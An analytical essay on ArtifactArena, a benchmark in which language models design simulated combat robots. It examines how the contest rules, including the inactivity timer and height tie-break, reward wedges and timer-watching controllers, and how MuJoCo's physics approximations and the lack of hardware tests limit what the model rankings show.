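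Fang and colleagues compared a language model's robot designs with random ones, scoring each robot by the distance it travelled divided by its volume. For a four-legged robot called Ant, random designs scored 13 and the model's designs 137. For a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, random designs scored 1,451 and the model's 1,537, only 6 per cent more. The researchers then showed the model its earlier designs and asked for something quite different each time. The scores rose to 487 for Ant and 9,557 for Half-Cheetah. For Half-Cheetah, this small change raised the score far more than replacing random designs with the model's had.

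The choice of score makes some of these designs look better than they would on distance alone. The final Half-Cheetah scored 41 times as high as the standard human design because it had roughly one seventy-seventh of the volume, but it travelled only about half as far. Fang and colleagues had asked for efficiency, so the model did what they wanted.

*Debate2Create* includes a rerun of Fang and colleagues' method in a different simulator, scored by distance alone. The method's Ant scored 87 per cent as much as the standard design in this rerun, but Fang and colleagues had reported 13 times the standard design's distance. The two studies trained and measured their robots differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. A design method's advantage in one set-up may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance in another.

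#### How far conventional search gets

Song and colleagues compared their method, in which a language model designs the robots, with one in which a language model only tuned the settings of a conventional evolutionary search, which produced designs by random changes. After 1,000 robots, the two methods scored almost the same on walking, with 10.67 for the language model's designs and 10.63 for the evolutionary search's. On catching a box, the scores were 0.816 and 0.802.

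The larger advantage was speed. On a carrying task, the method in which the model designed the robots needed an average of 719 tests to reach a set standard, compared with 979 for the rival method. On a pushing task, the averages were 528 and 889, but with five runs per method, that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Conventional search also contributed to these results, because it supplied the first few generations of robots before the model took over.

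*Debate2Create* also compares its language-model system with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict which design is worth testing next. With 80 designs each, the language-model system reached 3.18 times the standard Ant's score and Bayesian optimisation reached 2.54 times, so conventional search achieved a good part of the improvement on Ant. On two other bodies, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, Bayesian optimisation's designs scored zero because they fell over or failed to move forward, while the language-model system beat the standard designs. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since Bayesian optimisation could change only the body and the language models could also rewrite the reward.

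Qiu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their system matched an earlier search program, RoboGrammar, on ridged ground and beat it on flat and icy ground, where it found a wheeled robot and a six-legged one. Each run took about 200 hours on graphics processors, compared with a published figure of 31 hours on ordinary processors for RoboGrammar. For each terrain, the researchers used the best robot from eight runs, a total of 12,800 attempts, in the comparison. They acknowledge that they did not test ordinary random mutation with the same parts and training, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed.

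#### What feedback adds

The main control in *Debate2Create* is the comparison closest to ArtifactArena's. In that system, one copy of the model proposes a body, another criticises it, and the first revises it before any training. After each round, four more copies comment on the best result. For the control, the same model produced 80 designs without this feedback. The best design from the debate scored 18 to 35 per cent higher than the best from the control, depending on the task, and 24 per cent higher on average.

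Feedback helped, but separate attempts had already produced most of the improvement. The final Ant scored about 3.2 times as high as the standard one. If feedback added at most 35 per cent, the best of the separate attempts must have reached about 2.4 times the standard Ant's score.

The control matched the number of robots trained but not the amount of text the model wrote. In each round of debate, 16 of the 36 calls produced first drafts, criticism and comments. This extra reasoning might account for some of the gain, regardless of how useful the test results were. ArtifactArena's comparison of harnesses leaves the same uncertainty.

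#### When search hides the differences between models

The debate system also ran on two smaller models. On Ant, GPT-5 nano reached 3.60 times the standard score, GPT-5 mini 3.23 and the much larger GPT-5.2 3.18. The differences were not statistically significant, but three runs per model may have been too few to detect a modest one. About 35 per cent of GPT-5 nano's designs failed, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-5 mini's and 16 per cent of GPT-5.2's.

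With 80 designs to choose from, these failures waste computing time but don't affect the final score. With ten calls, as in ArtifactArena, failures hurt a model's score much more, so the size of the budget helps determine whether the benchmark rewards reliability. The task matters too. The Ant's body has only ten adjustable numbers, and a weak model may find good values for them almost as easily as a strong one.

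Other results suggest that search does not always remove the differences between models. In Qiu and colleagues' system, GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced better robots than two smaller models, and in Song and colleagues' system, GPT-4o mini outperformed the older GPT-3.5. The wide spread of ratings in ArtifactArena also suggests this. Its task leaves far more for the model to decide, including the whole controller, and ten calls are too few for blind trial and error to compensate much for a weaker model.

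ArtifactArena has no entry from a conventional search program, and adding one would be the most direct way to find out what a given rating requires. An engineer could describe a plain two-wheeled wedge with a dozen adjustable numbers, such as its width, ramp angle, wheel position and braking distance. A program could then vary the numbers at random over thousands of simulated matches and enter the best design. If that robot reached 1300, the same rating for a model's similar wedge would be weak evidence of design knowledge. If it stayed near the average of 1000, GPT-6 Astra's 1352 from separate attempts would be strong evidence, since the model reached it without seeing any matches.

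## What the contest rules reward

A robot in ArtifactArena can win without damaging or even touching its opponent. It wins if its opponent is the first to meet any of the five conditions for losing.

### How a match ends

Two robots start at random positions and headings on the 15-metre platform. They play each random start twice, swapping places, so neither gets the better position more often. After every controller call, the simulator checks whether either robot has lost. Tiwary and colleagues list the causes in order of priority:

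1. The controller crashes or returns an invalid command.
2. Any part of the robot touches the floor below the platform.
3. The robot extends beyond its size box.
4. No two positions of its centre of mass over the past ten seconds are at least half a metre apart.
5. Its body makes the physics calculation break down, with infinite or undefined forces.

If the two robots break different rules in the same hundredth of a second, the one that broke the rule higher on the list loses. If they break the same rule, they tie, unless it is the inactivity rule. When both robots stall at once, the one whose centre of mass is more than 1 centimetre higher wins. A match that reaches 300 seconds is a draw.

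Under these rules, a robot that follows its opponent over the edge still wins if the opponent touches the floor first. A robot whose lifting arm leaves the size box loses, even if the opponent bent the arm outwards. The rules also do not penalise a robot for avoiding a fight. A fast one could circle out of reach for five minutes without triggering the inactivity rule and draw every match, although the prompt discourages this by describing such a robot as a failure.

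### Why a wedge wins a pushing match

The most direct way to win is to push the opponent off the platform, and a robot can push only as hard as its wheels can grip. Two robots at the 800-kilogram limit, both on rubber wheels with a friction coefficient of 1.6, each weigh about 7,850 newtons. Each can push with at most 1.6 times its weight, or about 12,560 newtons, before its wheels slip, so neither can move the other if they meet head on.

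If one robot gets a wedge under the other and carries half its weight, the first robot's wheels support 1,200 kilograms and the second's only 400. Their pushing limits become about 18,840 newtons and 6,280 newtons, so the wedge robot can push three times as hard. If both robots push at their limits, the difference would accelerate the locked pair at about 7.9 metres per second squared, moving it the 7.5 metres from the centre to the edge in 1.4 seconds.

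The advantage grows quickly with the share of the weight that the wedge carries.

| Share of opponent's weight carried | Wedge robot's limit | Opponent's limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,560 N | 12,560 N | 1 |
| A quarter | 15,700 N | 9,420 N | 1.7 |
| Half | 18,840 N | 6,280 N | 3 |
| Three-quarters | 21,980 N | 3,140 N | 7 |

For robots of equal weight on the same material, the ratio of the wedge's grip to its opponent's is (1 + *f*) / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the opponent's weight that the wedge carries. The ratio doesn't depend on friction or weight, so a slippery platform or a lower weight limit would not change the wedge's advantage. A wedge can also make up for being light. A 400-kilogram robot would normally have half the grip of an 800-kilogram one, but carrying half of the heavier robot's weight would give it twice the grip.

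Motors hardly constrain the design. With wheels 20 centimetres in radius, a push of 18,840 newtons requires about 3,770 newton metres of torque. Motors that strong add only 38 kilograms, so most of the robot's weight can go into ballast.

The example leaves out most of what makes the manoeuvre difficult. The robot must first get its wedge under something, and if both robots have wedges, the one with the lower lip usually has the better chance. A heavy load at the front can tip the carrier forward and lift its rear wheels. The opponent may drive up the slope and over the top, or arrive fast enough for momentum to matter more than grip. The example also assumes that the extra weight rests on the wheels. If it rested on a tungsten blade scraping along the platform, the blade would add drag instead of grip, and the wedge robot's limit would fall to about 11,000 newtons. The wedge robot would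 still win, because the opponent would still have lost half its grip.

Claude Fable 5.1 planned for this problem when it designed a robot called Groundhog Tungsten. The robot slides its blade under the opponent, then lifts an arm to "transfer their front-axle weight onto our front tyres". Near the edge, it lowers the arm and reverses to drop the opponent. One of the model's robots also has a controller that estimates the weight on each wheel from the contact forces and limits the motor torque to keep the tyres from slipping.

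### What the models built

Tiwary and colleagues examined 630 robots from all 21 models to see which designs were most common. The simulator could build 509 of them, of which 208, or about 41 per cent, had a powered scoop or plough. Flippers appeared on 31, spinners or drums on 21, clamps on ten and movable weights on three. At least 236 had none of these five mechanisms. A plain wedge on wheels would be in this last group because it has no powered mechanism, so the number of robots built to get under an opponent is probably well above 208.

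Some of the drums were built to move the opponent rather than strike it. GPT-5.6 Sol's Gravemouth Leviathan had a rubber drum that turned upwards at the front to drag the opponent onto its wedge. Drums and flywheels built for striking had less success. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Centrifuge carried a 188-kilogram vertical drum whose reaction torque flipped Centrifuge itself onto its back, and GPT-5.6 Terra's Orbitbreaker had an aluminium flywheel with eight teeth. Neither won a match. Since the simulator does not model damage, a blow can move or overturn an opponent but cannot break it.

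The models also designed defences against other robots' wedges. GPT-5.4 gave its Tungsten Manta side skirts to keep opponents from getting underneath, and GLM-5.3 put a foam dome on one of its robots so that a climber would slide off. Skirts appeared on 29 per cent of robots designed without feedback and 51 per cent of those from the revision harness, while the share with domed roofs rose from 3 to 7 per cent. The slab used in the revision trials cannot drive under anything, so the models must have added most of these defences to counter opponents their robots had not faced.

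The counts are limited evidence about what the rules reward because they show what models proposed, not what won. The prompt may also have encouraged wedges, since it mentions "tapered leading edges" among the shapes worth considering. The researchers also show eight leading robots that they describe as having eight different winning strategies. These robots were chosen for display, so they can't show how often each strategy works, but they do suggest that the wedge has not replaced every other design.

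### Controllers that watch the clock

A robot can also win through the inactivity rule. Suppose one robot gets stuck 40 seconds into a match, its opponent drives up and pins it at 43 seconds, and neither moves after that. The stuck robot reaches its ten-second limit at about 50 seconds and loses, while its opponent has about three seconds left. Backing off to charge again could free the stuck robot and prevent this win.

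Several models wrote controllers that take the opponent's timer into account. Kimi K3's controller holds a pin if the opponent's timer will run out first. Claude Fable 5.1's stays still if the opponent stopped first and retreats if the opponent moves. GLM-5.3's sorts opponents into spinners, flyers and robots that stay near the edge. Against a flyer out of reach, it patrols the centre and waits for the other robot's timer to run out. Across all the controllers, Tiwary and colleagues found 209 names for modes of behaviour, including "holdout" and "activity_win" as well as more obvious ones such as "chase".

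The height tie-break led to stranger machinery. GPT-5.3-Codex's Wedgewarden Atlas lifts a tungsten weight when both robots are close to timing out, and one of Claude Fable 5.1's robots raises a mast. Even a small lift can decide the tie-break. In an 800-kilogram robot, raising a 320-kilogram weight by 10 centimetres lifts the centre of mass by 4 centimetres, which would beat an otherwise identical opponent. A low, heavy wedge would lose this tie-break to almost any other robot, but a movable weight lets it stay low while it pushes and raise its centre of mass when time is running out.

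The tie-break applies only if both robots reach the limit in the same hundredth of a second. This is most likely if neither has moved since the start, or if the two have locked together, slid some distance and stopped. The tie-break may decide very few matches. The simulator records why each match ended, so the organisers could count the wins from falls, stalls and tie-breaks, and check whether some models depended on one of these more than other models did.

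The inactivity rule may also have a loophole, because it is based on the movement of a robot's centre of mass, not its wheels. A pinned robot could in principle restart its timer by moving a weight inside itself. GPT-5.4's Centerline Kraken has a 553-kilogram core that slides along two axes. If the whole robot weighs 800 kilograms, moving the core 72 centimetres while the chassis stays put would shift the centre of mass by about half a metre. The core's stated purpose was leverage, with no mention of the timer.

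### How real robot combat differs

ArtifactArena is partly inspired by televised robot combat, but its rules are closer to those of sumo. In most combat events, robots try to disable each other, and judges choose the winner if both can still move at the end. The rules of NHRL (2025), an American league with classes at 3, 12 and 30 pounds, differ from ArtifactArena's on almost every point that affects how well a wedge performs.

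| | ArtifactArena | NHRL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Usual early endings | A robot falls off or stalls | A robot fails to move during a ten-second count, or its team gives up |
| Pins | No time limit | Release within 10 seconds |
| Time runs out | Draw | Judges decide |
| Neither robot engages | Higher centre of mass wins if both stall at once | Coin toss |
| Weapon | Optional | Required |

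Each NHRL judge divides 6 points between the robots for control, 6 for damage and 5 for aggression. Pushing and pinning therefore earn points, but a robot that avoids its opponent loses aggression points. Attacks with a fixed wedge count towards aggression mainly as a tie-breaker. Claude Fable 5.1's habit of waiting for the other robot's timer would do badly under these rules. Under RoboGames' *Combat Robot Rules*, three judges also decide the result if neither robot has won by knockout after three minutes.

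Wedges can still succeed at such events. MIT's *Final Project*, a student's diary of building a one-pound combat robot, describes them as simple, effective machines that win through control and durability. Organisers have repeatedly tried to restrict them for that reason.

SparkFun's *AVC Combat Bots Rules and Errata* (2016) records a dispute over wedge-shaped robots. The organiser blamed "boring low-tech wedges" for dull fights on an earlier television show and had adopted a rule that the lowest inch of a robot's sides must be vertical. Many harmless parts on robots this small would have broken the rule, so the organiser dropped the measurement and instead banned wedges "by intent of design", meaning robots designed mainly to get under an opponent and bully it. One entrant replied that banning every way of getting underneath would exclude the previous year's entire lightest class.

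The vertical-side rule came from SPARC, a shared rulebook for robot combat, and entrants suspected that SparkFun had copied the section for a different class. Version 1.3 of the SPARC rules is milder. It allows powered wedges without restriction and limits a robot to one passive wedge.

Other organisers instead addressed the problem by requiring a weapon. From May 2022, NHRL's *Bot Design Rules* (2022) required every robot to have an active weapon, meaning one that works independently of the wheels. The rules exempted "thwackbots", which swing an unpowered hammer by turning sharply, but the league had removed that exemption by 2025. NHRL's *Active weapon* states, "A wedge is never an active weapon." Builders may still fit a wedge if the robot also has an active weapon. A student contest described in RoboJackets' *Battlebots Rules 2025* (2025) has a similar requirement, intended to keep fights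 interesting for the audience and to keep testing the students' engineering.

An uneven arena floor can also put wedges at a disadvantage. According to a copy of its 2015 design rules, BattleBots warned builders that the floor might not be flat, that its panels might differ in height and that obstacles at least an inch tall might pop up. A blade that scrapes along the floor can catch on a raised panel. ArtifactArena's platform is perfectly flat, so a designer can set a wedge's lip as low as the simulator allows.

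Human organisers can change the rules when one design becomes too successful. Tiwary and colleagues keep theirs fixed so that a difference between two ratings reflects the robots and not a change in the task. This is sensible for a benchmark, but if one kind of body came to dominate, later models would mostly compete to refine it, and the same rules would test a narrower skill.

### Engineering to a specification, or skill at one rulebook

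There is a good case for counting all of this as engineering, since engineers work to specifications and every specification contains arbitrary numbers. All 21 models received the same rules and a prompt inviting them to use any design that the simulator and the building rules permit. Clients also value engineers who read a specification closely, and to exploit the tie-break, a model had to find one sentence in a very long document, work out when it would apply, and then change both the body and the controller.

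One objection is that much of the result is useless outside this contest. A mast that rises to win a stall would only add weight elsewhere, and a very low 800-kilogram wedge suits a flat platform but would get stuck on a kerb. A model could also lead the rankings because it had learned more about robot combat than its rivals, without being better at designing machines in general. ArtifactArena also allows anything its code accepts, whereas NHRL asks builders not to exploit loopholes and has stewards to deal with those who do.

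People have been building wedges and arguing about them online for decades, so a model could copy the idea from its training data without understanding why it works. The height tie-break seems to be peculiar to this contest; NHRL tosses a coin when neither robot has engaged. A model that raises a mast to win a stall is therefore more likely to have reasoned from the rules it was given. The mast may be better evidence of reasoning than the wedge, even though it has the least use outside this contest and looks much less like sound engineering.

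Other abilities matter beyond the ring, such as estimating the load on each wheel, braking in time and driving on after being overturned. A rating combines these abilities with the tricks, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. If most of GPT-6 Astra's wins came from pushing opponents off, its lead would be stronger evidence of skill in mechanics than if many were decided by the timer.

### Changing the rules

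The most direct way to find out how much the ranking depends on this game is to change the game. Some changes need no new robots. For example, the organisers could measure the effect of the height tie-break by counting as ties all the matches it decided and recalculating the ratings. If hardly any model changed rank, that would suggest the masts and movable weights have little effect on the ranking.

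They could also replay the existing robots under new conditions, such as a ring ten metres across or a longer inactivity limit. This would take only computing time, but the results would be harder to interpret. The controller receives the ring's radius with every observation, so one that uses this number could adapt to a smaller platform, while one with a radius of 7.5 metres written into its code might drive off the edge. The replay would partly test how carefully each model had written its program, which is worth knowing but is a different question.

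For a proper test, the models would have to read the new rules and design new robots. With separate attempts and the same budget as in the original comparison, this would take 630 calls per set of rules. The choice of rules matters, because several obvious changes would leave the wedge's advantage in place. Lower friction and a lower weight limit would both do so, for the reason given by the formula above. These changes would be more informative:

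- Raised seams a few centimetres high across the platform would catch low blades.
- A minimum ground clearance, or vertical sides near the floor as in the early SPARC rule, would restrict wedges directly.
- A ten-second limit on pins, as at NHRL, would force a robot to release its opponent and attack again.
- A contest over an object, like the one Sims ran with a cube, would keep the opponent but remove the edge.

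Changing the number of robots would also change what the contest tests. In a November 2025 contest for autonomous sumo robots, eight robots entered the ring together and the arena shrank around them (Ontario Tech University, *The 2025 Annual Engineering Robotics Competition*, 2025). A robot that committed to pushing one opponent could expose its side to six others, so a good controller would have to time its attacks. Avoiding opponents might also become a sound strategy instead of a way to get a draw.

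The organisers would need repeat runs under the original rules for comparison, as they would after changing the prompt. If a model ranked first on the flat platform but fell to the middle of the ranking once the floor had seams, its flat-platform rating would mostly measure how well it builds low wedges.

No one appears to have published such a test. Tiwary and colleagues replayed the leading robots from new random starts, but under the same rules. The raised seams would be a good change to try first. Adding them would take only a few lines in the platform description and a sentence in the prompt, and they would affect the feature that the largest group of robots with powered mechanisms relies on.

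## What the simulator leaves out or gets wrong

Some of ArtifactArena's rules are arbitrary, but every model could read them before designing its robot. The physics engine, MuJoCo, adds other conditions, some of which no real machine would meet. A robot can therefore win because it is well designed or because it happens to suit MuJoCo's approximations.

### How MuJoCo computes a contact

When a steel block lands on a steel plate, the force between them rises and falls within a fraction of a millisecond. A simulator that treats both as perfectly rigid has to find forces that prevent any overlap between surfaces and obey the laws of friction. According to MuJoCo's overview, the usual way of posing this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. MuJoCo avoids the difficulty by letting surfaces overlap slightly, which makes the calculation a convex optimisation,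 so the solver can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. MuJoCo's *Computation* describes this treatment of contact as unique to the engine.

At every step, the engine finds the pairs of shapes that touch or overlap, decides how quickly each pair should separate, and then solves for all the contact forces together. For a single contact without friction, the rule is

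*a*₁ = (1 − *d*) *a*₀ − *d* (*bv* + *kr*)

Here *r* is the gap between the surfaces, which is negative when they overlap, and *v* is the rate at which the gap changes. The gap's acceleration is *a*₀ without the contact and *a*₁ with it. The term *kr* acts like a spring that pushes the surfaces apart, and *bv* acts like a shock absorber. The number *d*, between 0 and 1, sets how firmly the engine enforces the contact.

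The engine calculates *b* and *k* from two settings, a time constant and a damping ratio. Genesis World, another simulator, follows the same convention. Its documentation, *Rigid constraint model*, explains that an overlap should shrink to nothing over roughly the time constant, without overshooting. Tiwary and colleagues use MuJoCo's default values, a time constant of 20 milliseconds (80 physics steps) and a damping ratio of 1, so colliding robots do not bounce. These settings make *b* roughly 100 and *k* roughly 2,500, while *d* rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first millimetre of overlap.

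For a block resting on one contact point, where gravity and the contact force cancel, the formula gives an overlap of about 0.4 millimetres, which would hardly matter. But if two solid blocks meet at 5 metres per second, they sink about 3.7 centimetres into each other before they start to separate. A plate thinner than that could end up on the wrong side of whatever it hit. A shorter time constant would reduce the overlap, and the time step is small enough to allow one. With a time constant of 2 milliseconds, the same crash would produce an overlap of less than 4 millimetres, although stiffer contacts are harder for the solver to compute accurately.

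ArtifactArena also uses the same contact settings for every material. Its foam is light but no softer than tungsten, and neither the 25-kilogram robot nor the 800-kilogram one squashes it.

Because MuJoCo's contacts are soft, two surfaces can creep slowly past each other below the limit set by the friction coefficient, when they should not slide at all. Simulated grip also rises in proportion to the weight on a tyre, whereas a real tyre's grip usually rises by a smaller proportion. In the earlier example, a robot whose wedge carried half of an equal opponent's weight had three times its opponent's grip. If the coefficient fell from 1.6 to 1.4 on the heavily loaded tyres and rose to 1.8 on the lightly loaded ones, the ratio would be about 2.3, so the wedge would still win, but less easily.

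ArtifactArena gives the robots' surfaces equal priority, so when two robots touch, MuJoCo uses the larger of the two friction coefficients, which a designer might not expect. A rubber tyre therefore grips a slippery plastic panel with the tyre's full coefficient of 1.6. The curve of GLM-5.3's foam dome may help to shed a climbing opponent, but the foam's low friction does nothing against rubber wheels.

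### What the simplifications favour

Other departures from reality come from the arena's own design, and each gives some kinds of robot an advantage.

| In the simulation | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Parts never bend, break or wear out | Thin blades, long arms, foam structures |
| Motors have no limit on speed, power or heat | Fast charges, powerful weapons |
| Cables and cranks need no physical space | Complicated linkages |
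| Controllers know the exact state of both robots | Interception, precise braking, tactics based on the timer |
| The match waits while a controller calculates | Long, elaborate programs |
| Custom shapes can have false contacts near sharp edges | Plain shapes, or custom ones with rounded edges |

Blades don't bend in the simulation, even if they are made of foam. Suppose a wedge has a steel blade 1 metre wide, 30 centimetres long and 5 millimetres thick, and its tip lifts half the weight of an 800-kilogram opponent. The stress where the blade joins the robot would be about 280 megapascals. Mild steel starts to bend permanently at about 250 megapascals, so a real builder would need a thicker blade, a stronger alloy or a brace.

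Engineers choose aluminium, titanium and carbon fibre because they are strong for their weight, but strength has no value in ArtifactArena, where even foam is indestructible. Foam is much lighter than all three and grips better. A designer can combine it with tungsten for ballast and rubber for traction, and would seldom need the others. A model that builds a titanium frame out of good engineering habit gains nothing from it, whereas a foam frame would save weight that could be used wherever it is most useful.

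Cables, which MuJoCo calls tendons, have no mass in ArtifactArena and cannot collide with anything, so a cable can run straight through a robot's other parts. In the large sampling run, 192 robots used motors that pulled on tendons. The prompt also allows a motor to apply force between two points on a robot with no rod, gear or piston between them. Models are asked to represent the physical parts of such mechanisms, but the mechanisms work in the simulator without them.

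The false contacts are an error in the engine rather than a simplification. MuJoCo tests whether a point is inside a custom mesh by checking which way the nearest triangle faces. Around a sharp edge this test can give the wrong answer, and the robot then collides with empty space. A wedge with a knife edge, the obvious use for a custom shape, is the shape most exposed to this error. The controller can't always detect the problem because it receives distances to the intended surface, so its distance to the opponent may be positive while the engine is already computing a collision. Tiwary and colleagues suggest rounding the edges with several small facets, but they don't guarantee that this will work.

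### A motor without limits

In ArtifactArena, a motor's mass does not depend on its speed, so a faster motor can deliver more power without weighing more. Power is torque multiplied by speed in radians per second. A motor with a torque of 2,000 newton metres adds 20 kilograms to the robot. At 100 radians per second (about 955 revolutions per minute), it delivers 200 kilowatts, or 10 kilowatts per kilogram. At 1,000 radians per second, it delivers 2,000 kilowatts and still weighs 20 kilograms.

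The first of these figures is high but not absurd. Motors in production electric cars typically produce a few kilowatts per kilogram at their peak, and some prototypes exceed 10. The torque is harder to match. A strong electric motor without gears produces perhaps 20 newton metres per kilogram, compared with 100 in ArtifactArena. Gears can multiply a motor's torque by five, but they also add weight and divide its output speed by five, while the simulated motor has the higher torque without the extra weight or lost speed.

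A real motor also loses torque as it speeds up. In the simplest case, torque falls steadily from its peak at a standstill to zero at top speed. A motor with a peak torque of 2,000 newton metres and a top speed of 100 radians per second would then deliver at most 50 kilowatts, which it would reach at half speed. At top speed it would deliver no power, while the simulated motor delivers 200 kilowatts.

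Heat would be the next problem. A motor delivering 200 kilowatts at 90 per cent efficiency would produce about 22 kilowatts of heat. Without cooling, that would warm 20 kilograms of copper and steel by about 2.6 degrees a second, taking it from room temperature to 150 degrees in under a minute. ArtifactArena's robots need no batteries, but a real robot running at that power for a full five-minute match would use about 18.5 kilowatt-hours of energy, which would require more than 90 kilograms of lithium-ion batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram.

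These freedoms help some robots much more than others. For example, an 800-kilogram robot with all its weight on driven rubber wheels, 20 centimetres in radius, can accelerate as fast as its grip allows with 25 kilograms of simulated motors. It reaches 12.5 metres per second after 5 metres, when it is using about 157 kilowatts. If its motors were limited to 30 kilowatts in total, it would reach only about 8 metres per second over the same distance and hit its opponent with less than half the energy.

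The two robots are almost equal in a slow pushing match, because the 30-kilowatt robot can still push at the limit of its grip up to about 2.4 metres per second. Heavier motors wouldn't handicap it much either, since most pushers benefit from weighing 800 kilograms anyway and could carry less ballast. Realistic motors would hurt a robot that relies on charging its opponent much more than they would hurt a wedge that gets underneath and shoves.

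### Perfect information and unlimited time

ArtifactArena's controllers receive exact positions and velocities with no delay. A real fighting robot has to estimate its opponent's position from sensors such as cameras and distance sensors, whose readings are noisy and slightly late. If two robots approach each other at 10 metres per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds makes that estimate wrong by half a metre.

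The controllers also receive information that would be hard to get on a real robot. The simulator adds up the force on every contact over all 40 physics steps between controller calls, and Claude Fable 5.1's traction control relied on these totals. A physical version would need force sensors in the wheels or an estimate based on the robot's acceleration. GPT-6 Astra's method of identifying weapons depends on knowing the strength of an opponent's motors, which no camera could measure.

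Under the rules given to models in the prompt, a controller can take any amount of time to return a command, because the simulation pauses until it does. In principle, a program could test hundreds of possible moves for each hundredth of a second of simulated time. A physical robot would have to keep moving while it calculated. The simulator also gives controllers perfect information, which removes the work of sensing and coping with uncertainty that takes up much of the effort in real robotics. The control problem is still not trivial, since many robots drive off the edge even with this information.

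### When the same match ends differently

ArtifactArena's website can simulate matches in a visitor's browser as well as on the researchers' computing cluster. Tiwary and colleagues found that the same match could end differently in the two places, although both used the same engine and match code.

The cause was rounding. A computer stores a position to about 16 significant digits, so results from two machines can differ in the last digit, which near the edge of the platform is roughly a millionth of a billionth of a metre. The difference would probably never show in a smoothly rolling ball, but it can matter in a fight, where a blade either slides under a bumper or catches on it, and a wheel either touches the ground or hangs just above it. Controllers add more thresholds. If a program reverses when the edge is less than 1.5 metres away, one machine may command full power forwards in the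 same hundredth of a second that the other commands full power backwards.

If the gap between the two simulations doubled every tenth of a second, it would grow from the last digit to a centimetre in about 43 doublings, or a little over four seconds. After that, the two matches could go completely differently.

The researchers traced the differences to two sources. Some mathematical functions, such as sine and cosine, rounded differently on the two systems, so the researchers made the browser use the cluster's versions. The other source affected only wheeled robots. When two cylinders lie exactly parallel, they touch along a line, and many points on it are equally valid contact points. The two versions of the engine could pick opposite ends of the line, so the researchers added a small patch that always breaks the tie the same way.

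In tests against the cluster, the browser version had to match the robots' masses and shapes to within a billionth and their starting positions to the last digit, and the same robot had to win for the same reason. Even so, a long match full of collisions will not stay identical on both systems. The website therefore shows recorded matches by redrawing the robots from positions saved 100 times a second in the original match.

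This sort of error is fairly harmless for a ranking. It can decide a close match, but there is no reason to expect it to favor one company's robot over another's, and repeated matches should average it out. Someone who tunes a robot in the browser until it just beats a rival should still expect some of those narrow wins to disappear when the matches are run on the cluster.

### Designs that exploit mistakes

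Errors that always help the same kind of robot are more worrying, because a designer can learn to exploit them. Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, warned that if a simulator leaked energy, even through rounding, evolution would inevitably produce creatures that exploited the leak. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2020) collects many such cases. In one, a program evolved to brake a landing aircraft as gently as possible applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero. The program received a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the plane.

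Evolution finds such mistakes in the simulator because it tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever scores well. A language model with ten calls has far fewer chances to find one by accident. But it may have read about MuJoCo's weaknesses in training, and in the workshop it can read the simulator's source code and run its own experiments.

Tiwary and colleagues block the obvious ways to exploit the simulator. They override collision settings, penalise robots that break the calculation, forbid motors attached to the world outside the robot, and stop controllers from altering the software libraries they share with the match code. These measures prevent tampering and the most extreme errors, but a robot that gained a little extra speed from a badly computed collision would not violate any rule.

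GLM-5.3's controller has a plan for opponents that fly. The prompt doesn't mention air, and without air, a robot whose motors only push its own parts against each other can't stay up. It could jump or exploit a fault in the physics. The plan may have been written with such a fault in mind, but the researchers describe no robot that stayed airborne, so it may simply have been a precaution.

A model that takes advantage of the unlimited motors is not cheating, because the prompt states that motors have no limits on speed, power, energy or heat, though the lack of limits makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic.

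### Do the errors favour some models?

Although every model's robots fight in the same simulator, its flaws can favor some models over others because the models design different kinds of robots. For example, a fault that makes sharp custom shapes collide with empty space does little harm to a model that builds with boxes, and the lack of heat limits gives little advantage to a model that builds slow wedges.

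Models may also score higher because they are familiar with simulators. When Claude Fable 5.1 repaired its oversized lifting robot, it first worked out that the size check used boxes that changed with the orientation of each part. This was good diagnosis, and engineers need to understand their test equipment, but a rating of how well a model understands machines should not depend heavily on knowing how a particular program measures them.

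Some evidence suggests that hidden faults in the simulator do not decide the ranking. For most models, the workshop did worse than revision, though it should have produced exceptional robots if MuJoCo offered easy wins to anyone who studied its code. The most common powered mechanisms were scoops and ploughs, which work for ordinary physical reasons. This doesn't rule out smaller effects, such as the simulator making low wedges somewhat more effective than they should be.

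The organisers could measure these effects without asking any model for a new robot, by replaying the leading robots with stiffer contacts, motors that weaken with speed, or a delay in the information the controllers receive. Running the robots in a different physics engine would be harder, because the file format and contact rules differ, but it would be the best check on MuJoCo's quirks. If the ranking barely changed, the approximations could not be affecting it much. A large change would be harder to interpret, because a controller written for perfect information might fail with a short delay even though its designer could have allowed for the delay if the prompt had mentioned it.

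### Would the ranking survive in hardware?

Even a simulator that is fair to all 21 models could rank them differently than real robots would. Finding out would require building the robots, and the closest evidence so far comes from a different kind of machine.

In their work with GPT-5 on flexible robots, Chen and colleagues tested three designs outside the simulator. Their success rate in simulation averaged 26.7 per cent over 14 tasks but varied widely between them.

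| Task | Designs that succeeded in simulation |
|---|---|
| Pushing a button | 78.7% |
| Crossing a gap | 53.3% |
| Crossing flat ground | 46.7% |
| Simple grasping | 33.3% |
| Catching a moving object | 26.7% |
| Delicate grasping | 20.0% |
| Opening drawers | 6.7% |
| Brushing a wall with controlled force | 0% |

The researchers built three of the best designs from printed parts. The first was a tapering arm that curled into a spiral to catch an object. The second was a gripper with three such arms as fingers, and the third had six fingers that twisted around small objects. All three did their tasks in the real world, and their movements looked much like those in the simulation.

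This shows that a language model can design a robot in MuJoCo that works when built, but not how often that happens. The researchers chose the three robots, all for grasping or catching, from designs that had already performed well, and they compared simulation with reality by eye. The tasks also made the robots easier to build, because each one sat on a large base with room for ordinary motors.

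Other successful designs could not be built as designed. In some, the tendons passed through parts of the robot, which real cables can't do. In others, the motors were more powerful for their size and weight than almost any existing technology allows. ArtifactArena also allows massless tendons and unlimited motor power, although it does make motors heavier as their torque increases. Chen and colleagues, who presented the work at a robotics conference in July 2026, call for stricter models of both tendons and motors. Their three robots can't be used to rank language models, since GPT-5 designed them all.

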